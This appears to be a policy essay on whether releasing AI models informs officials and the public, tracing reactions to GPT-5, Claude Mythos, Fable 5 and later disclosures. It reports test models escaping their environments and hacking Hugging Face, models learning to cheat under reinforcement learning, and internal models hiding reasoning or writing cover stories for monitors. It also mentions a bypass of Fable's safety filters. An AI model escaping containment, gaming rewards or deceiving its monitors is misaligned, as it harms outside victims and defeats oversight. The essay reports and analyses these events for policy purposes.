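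|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | −8.1 | +16.0 | 139.7 |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | +5.3 | −10.5 | 143.0 (Opus) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | −3.5 | +10.3 | 150.0 |

GPT-5 was the strongest of the three models, but it had a much worse reception than Claude 4, which scored below o3, a model already on sale. Anthropic released Claude 4 together with general access to its programming tool, Claude Code, so people could immediately put the model to use. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drew so many new users that the service kept failing. Redditors praised R1's engineering but complained that they couldn't access it.

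After GPT-5's launch, the complaints that grew most were about lost features, forced upgrades and declining quality. Some people had grown attached to the older GPT-4o as a companion. The mood partly recovered in November with GPT-5.1. That model scored 149.6 on the index, no better than GPT-5, so greater ability doesn't seem to explain the recovery. The researchers attribute it mostly to the backlash dying down.

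OpenAI's presentation had caused a different problem with GPT-4o in May 2024. Posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest jump for any theme in the study. Users wanted to know why they couldn't yet use the live voice conversation and video that OpenAI had demonstrated, and few of the posts were about the quality of the model's writing. Timing probably contributed too, because OpenAI had gone about 14 months without a new flagship model and negative posts had been rising throughout.

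The study can't separate the effects of ability, timing and presentation on people's reactions, because many things changed at each launch. But complaints about declining quality are claims about what the model can do, and they rose after GPT-5 even though measured scores rose too. On Reddit, at least, the impression the product made seems to have affected opinion more than the model's progress did.

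### Whether the next release corrects the mistake

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that a disappointing model does little lasting harm, because the next strong model will correct people's beliefs. The mood among people who follow AI closely reversed within about six months. By early 2026 METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024 (*METR Time Horizons*). That February, new results turned the mood "from feverish to panicked", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). But the people who follow AI closely were reacting to a published graph that most ChatGPT users had probably never seen.

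Stronger models did not visibly change Sacks's mind. In January 2026 he was still warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race (Fortune (2026)). That August he complained that Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). If GPT-5 had misled him, a year of better models should have begun to correct his view. His consistency suggests that officials with firm views use launches to support those views, whatever the launches show.

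Officials without firm views present the harder problem, because their attention may swing from alarm to complacency and back. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that within two days members of both parties were calling for action. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", though Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years. Such moods pass faster than laws can be written. The EU took more than two and a half years to agree on its AI Act, and a bill on that schedule could be introduced during a panic and reach its final vote just after a disappointing launch.

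Yet GPT-5 did not stop regulation in 2025. California passed its law on large AI developers the month after the launch, and American searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August because of Adam Raine's death. People can demand protection from the chatbots they already use without believing that much stronger ones are coming. Complacency about progress threatens only the rules meant for models that don't exist yet.

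For those rules, officials need evidence of the pace of AI that doesn't depend on how a launch went. METR published GPT-5's time horizon when the model came out, so anyone who looked could see that it was on trend. Such evidence is becoming harder to produce. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

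## Models that alarmed governments without being released

Claude Mythos Preview alarmed senior officials in several countries even though hardly anyone could use it, whereas many people used GPT-5 and concluded that AI had stalled. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The same day, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of some of the largest American banks to warn them about it. By comparison, the White House took 155 days after ChatGPT's launch to call in the heads of AI companies.

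The difference in response times is, by itself, weak evidence against the argument for early release. Officials seem to have responded much faster to a description of a model than to a product that anyone could try, but the two cases differ in many other ways.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Mythos as a general-purpose model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners,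 including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other AI developers had models as good.

The company also gave outsiders some ways to check its account. It published technical details of flaws that the maintainers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can turn back into the text. Once Anthropic reveals one of these flaws, outsiders can compute the hash of its description and confirm that the company already had that description in April.

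The law firm Stephenson Harwood recounts that people disagreed about how much this mattered and that governments wanted independent verification. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and had been testing models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older ones. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a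 well-defended system.

These results support Anthropic's description, but they also make the alarm harder to explain, because an attentive official could have been worried by winter. Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. The institute had also published estimates of how quickly AI's hacking abilities were doubling, which it shortened from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

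The April model was the first to finish the whole attack, and Anthropic was forgoing sales because of what it could do. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude had been a costly signal too, but almost nobody heard about it until later. This time the company announced the delay, and withholding the model became a large part of the warning. The delay may have cost Anthropic somewhat less than it appeared to, because Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that the company had agreed to wait until officials had "figured everything out".

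### How fast officials reacted

Anthropic said it had already been talking to American officials about the model, so the meeting on 7 April was hardly a response to that day's announcement. A press report, *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026), had also described the model on 27 March. About a week before the announcement, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about security and cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call with a slightly different list of participants, so either one date is slightly wrong or there were two calls.

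In April the Treasury called bank CEOs to a meeting at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) explains that they were easy to gather because many had come to Washington for a meeting of their own lobby group. The Treasury was meeting possible victims of the technology, whereas the White House's 2023 meeting was with the companies that made it.

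| Step taken by the US government | After ChatGPT's launch | After the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials question the heads of AI companies | 155 days | About a week before |
| The president signs an order on advanced AI | 334 days | 56 days |
| Officials order a company to cut off access to a model | Did not happen | 66 days |
| *For comparison:* the public can use a model of that class | Launch day | 63 days |

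Even the 155 days depend on which event started the clock. Counting from GPT-4's release instead gives 51.

Unlike their predecessors in 2022, officials in 2026 also knew the executives and had spent three years hearing what AI might do next. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario in which AI escapes its makers' control within a few years. It was also clear who should respond to a threat to banks, because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve are responsible for the stability of the banking system. Regulators already made banks hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks. In December 2022, no official had the job of deciding what a chatbot meant for schools, newspapers and office work together.

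The Trump administration had little political reason to hurry on Anthropic's behalf. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic was fighting the label in court, and Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that several people would not discuss the model because of the litigation. The meeting went ahead anyway, and Canada's central bank met Canadian lenders about Mythos that Friday. The officials who hurried despite the dispute were probably worried.

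These problems weaken the comparison of response times, but powerful officials did act on a model that the public could not try and that presumably few of them had tried. According to Josh Hawley, the Senate had needed the public to notice AI first in 2023, whereas in 2026 a technical disclosure was enough to prompt the Treasury to act.

An advocate of early release could answer that Anthropic was able to alarm officials without releasing its model only because ChatGPT came first. Newspapers described LaMDA in 2022, when the public could not use it either, and interest in AI did not change. Perhaps officials believed Anthropic because they had used chatbots for three years and watched them improve. That seems at least partly right. It would mean that ChatGPT's launch was valuable because it taught officials something they needed to learn once, which is a weaker claim than that every new model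 must reach the public for people to stay informed.

Officials also paid attention to Anthropic's Mythos much sooner than they acted on it. Bankers were warned on the first day, and at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, officials had "far more questions than answers", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks and power plants, would normally have led the response. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration had spent a year cutting the agency's staff and money, and that two weeks after the announcement Anthropic had briefed CISA but the agency still had no access to the model. Anthropic briefed technology chiefs at federal agencies on 7 and 8 May (Washington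 Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026)). By early July CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government software, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

### The release in June

President Trump signed his order on 2 June, while the model was still unavailable to the public. Lawyers writing for Mondaq call it a notable departure for the government that had revoked Biden's AI order, and they name Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst. Trump had pulled an earlier version amid worries about competitiveness (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides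 which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before passing it to other trusted partners. That section of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public and gave vetted partners a companion model, Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable had filters that blocked answers in risky areas such as hacking and biology and usually passed those questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that at least 95 per cent of sessions never triggered the filters.

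Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. It could comply only by switching both off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the directive gave no details, but it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's filters. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the method turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

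So a second jump did follow the release, and it was more forceful than the first. Officials held meetings in April but shut down a product in June. Intelligence officials from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) then warned that AI cyberattacks on advanced systems were months away, not years (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, although Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite optimal.

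An apparent hole in the filters triggered the directive, and nothing suggests that officials were responding to astonished users as they had in 2023. The episode therefore gives less support than it seems to for the view that release itself causes the shock. Government staff had spent weeks helping to test those filters before the launch. Early access made them familiar with the model but did not prevent an abrupt decision, perhaps because the people who tested Fable were not the ones who signed the directive.

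The release would have taught the public little about what had alarmed the Treasury. Anyone who bought Fable 5 to see how well it could break into computers would have got a refusal, or an answer from Opus 4.8. It is hard to release a model with dangerous abilities in a way that is both safe and informative, because the safeguards hide the abilities that were supposed to serve as the warning.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose them. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on procedures for future models and report malicious use, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Also on 30 June, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and some European lawmakers were calling Washington's power to cut off access a "kill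 switch". The arrangement is still broadly in place. Anthropic now sells Claude Fable 5.2 to paying customers with filters for hacking and biology, and keeps the corresponding Mythos model for people it has vetted.

### Warnings from inside the companies

The next alarm came in July, when OpenAI models under test hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Around the same time, Anthropic made a similar admission about its own models. Both companies said their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both paused some testing (Associated Press, in MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). In late August, OpenAI conceded that it could have acted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

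This comes closer to a warning shot than ChatGPT did. It harmed an outside victim, did limited damage, and revealed a danger that people could previously dismiss as speculation. An earlier release could not have taught the same lesson, because the incident showed what models do when their developers lose track of them. The public depended on two companies to admit what had happened.

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, gave the warning about gambling with people's lives that alarmed both parties in September. His posts on X explaining his resignation from Anthropic drew 142 million views within about a day and a half, although Axios described him as a low-level employee who had been there for four months. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher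 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Senator Chris Murphy spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu revived his proposal for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for colleagues. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that within days, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate had backed the same legislation, and credits the letter with doing what a decade of hearings and vetoed bills had not.

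Coxon's letter mostly offered his own judgment, and other insiders, including Jan Leike and Geoffrey Hinton, had given similar warnings when they left AI companies. Hugging Face had already unsettled Washington when the letter arrived, only weeks before an election season in which data centres had become unpopular. The letter's effect therefore can't be attributed to the information in it. It also seems to have affected the public much less than Congress, since answers to Anthropic's survey of what Americans expect from AI changed little between August and late September.

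Some disclosures require much less trust from the public. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The problem is famous and has a yes-or-no answer, and mathematicians can check the proof without using the model or trusting Anthropic. But the proof can show the public only that an internal model is very good at mathematics, which is little evidence of whether the same model would obey its instructions.

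The cryptography disclosures show the limits of this kind of evidence. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, explained that outsiders can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the relevant theorem.

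By December neither kind of check was possible. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had planned.

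Three days earlier, three federal bodies had also said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone issued a separate notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin's security depends on one family of encryption mathematics. The companies' statement did not say whether that family was affected, so traders had to guess. Bitcoin rose by about 3 per cent after the statement and then lost the gain.

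Secrecy was probably right in December, since details would have helped attackers. But it means that when the stakes are high, developers have to ask for trust instead of showing their evidence.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, some people at both companies wanted to withhold models permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the companies had models far stronger than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others thought the companies should stop training new ones. A third group believed researchers could still solve the control problem.

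The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also rewards it for finding ways to cheat as it gets more capable. Researchers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story.

Two dozen anonymous sources are a small fraction of the companies' staff, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Neither company denied the debate, though. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that might slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it trains and uses models as well as for what it releases.

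The Hugging Face attack supports this, since internal models carried it out. An internal model can still attack other computers, deceive the researchers who rely on it, and help its developer build a stronger successor. Withholding a model mainly protects against misuse by customers, which is a real danger but not the one these employees were describing.

An internal-only policy would also bring back something like the years of private development that Altman had warned against. It would be somewhat less secret, because the companies would presumably keep selling specialised products based on the models, and proofs and medicines would still appear. People would see these results but not what the models were like, and the only detailed account of the models would come from the companies.

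### Whether the warnings are marketing

Axios found that critics see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. There are reasons to be suspicious. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5, and it charged twice as much for the model as for Opus 4.8. Two months of headlines about a model too dangerous to sell probably helped the company.

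The evidence on Mythos mostly supports Anthropic. Simon Willison, a programmer who had written about ChatGPT's launch, thought on the day of the announcement that the restrictions sounded necessary (Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). A week later he wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the British tests backed up Anthropic's claims. Maintainers had patched real flaws. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also played the model down, which an advertiser probably wouldn't do. He told a conference that Mythos was not a "special model", that other companies would match it within months and that open Chinese models would within about a year and a half (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon exceeded the British institute's trend, as Mythos had.

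The alarm was also bad for business. It helped create the climate in which the government switched off Anthropic's best product for more than two weeks, and Coxon's letter is unlikely to have pleased a company preparing to sell shares. Still, a warning can be sincere and accurate and also help sales. The harder problem is that a company decides which of its models' abilities to publicise, because outside tests will usually expose an exaggerated claim eventually, but nobody can test an ability that the company never mentions.

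### Other ways to inform people

If developers don't release their strongest models, people who want accurate beliefs about AI have several other sources. These differ in who learns from them and whom everyone else has to trust.

| Method | Who learns what | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Anyone who looks learns scores and trends; mostly specialists look | Whoever runs the tests and chooses which to publish |
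| Limited access | Selected companies and agencies learn what the model does to their own systems | The developer, to choose users well; the users, to keep it secure |
| Outside evaluators with internal access | Governments learn whether the developer's account holds up; the public learns what the evaluator may print | The evaluator, and the developer to supply its strongest model |
| Interactive demonstrations | Officials see one danger for themselves | The people who chose the example |
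| Legal reporting duties | Officials learn of incidents and abilities before the public does | Companies, to report honestly; officials, to understand and act |

Published results have usually been accurate but have often gone unnoticed. METR's measurements showed that GPT-5 was on trend while much of the press was writing that progress had stalled. The British institute had roughly halved its estimate of the doubling time before most bankers had heard of Mythos. Officials seem to notice such results only when somebody important draws attention to them, as a developer did in April by refusing to sell its model.

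Limited access teaches a small group a great deal. During tests with American intelligence agencies, Mythos found weaknesses in classified government systems within hours, according to the trade publication Capacity, citing the Associated Press, though this doesn't mean that it could have exploited them so quickly. The agencies could not have learned this from a published score. But Anthropic's first list of users left out CISA and included few of the firms that protect water and power systems. Wider access would have informed more people, but it would also have led to more leaks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, reports that unauthorised users reached the model through an outside vendor within about two weeks, and that Anthropic then revoked their access. The administration reportedly asked Anthropic to stop adding users.

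Outside evaluators come closest to solving the problem of trust, and the institute's test of Mythos is the best evidence that they can. Within about a week, it confirmed and qualified the main claim and compared the model with its predecessors on the same scale. METR also does some of its work with access to developers' internal information. Outside evaluation depends on developers giving evaluators access and letting them publish their findings. It will also become less reliable if the strongest models hide their reasoning, since an evaluator who visits for a few weeks is unlikely to catch what the developer's own monitors miss.

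Of these methods, demonstrations have the least evidence behind them. CivAI, an organisation that builds interactive tools for policymakers, lets state and local officials try out deepfakes, phishing messages and other risks for themselves. Richard Blumenthal similarly opened the 2023 Senate hearing with a clone of his own voice. Unlike filtered products, demonstrations can show dangerous abilities directly. But unless a developer cooperates, they can show only what models already on the market can do, which leaves out the internal models that matter most here. The closest to a success with an internal model is a White House briefing on Mythos, after which Vance, a champion of deregulation, reportedly grew much more concerned. However, that was a briefing by government staff rather than an interactive demonstration, and Vance was already interested in the subject.

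Reporting duties would make disclosure less dependent on a company's goodwill. So far the most important disclosures of 2026 seem to have been largely voluntary. Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos, both companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly, and Trump's June order asks developers to volunteer their models. The closest thing to a duty is the set of promises Anthropic made to get Fable back on sale, after the government threatened another shutdown. Anthropic has asked for a more regular, statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases on technical grounds.

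It is too early to know how well a legal duty would work, since Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement and California's law is only about a year old. The events of December suggest that informing the government may not be enough to inform the public. The government had known of the cryptographic weaknesses for some time when it warned the public, but its agencies still issued two notices that journalists could not reconcile.
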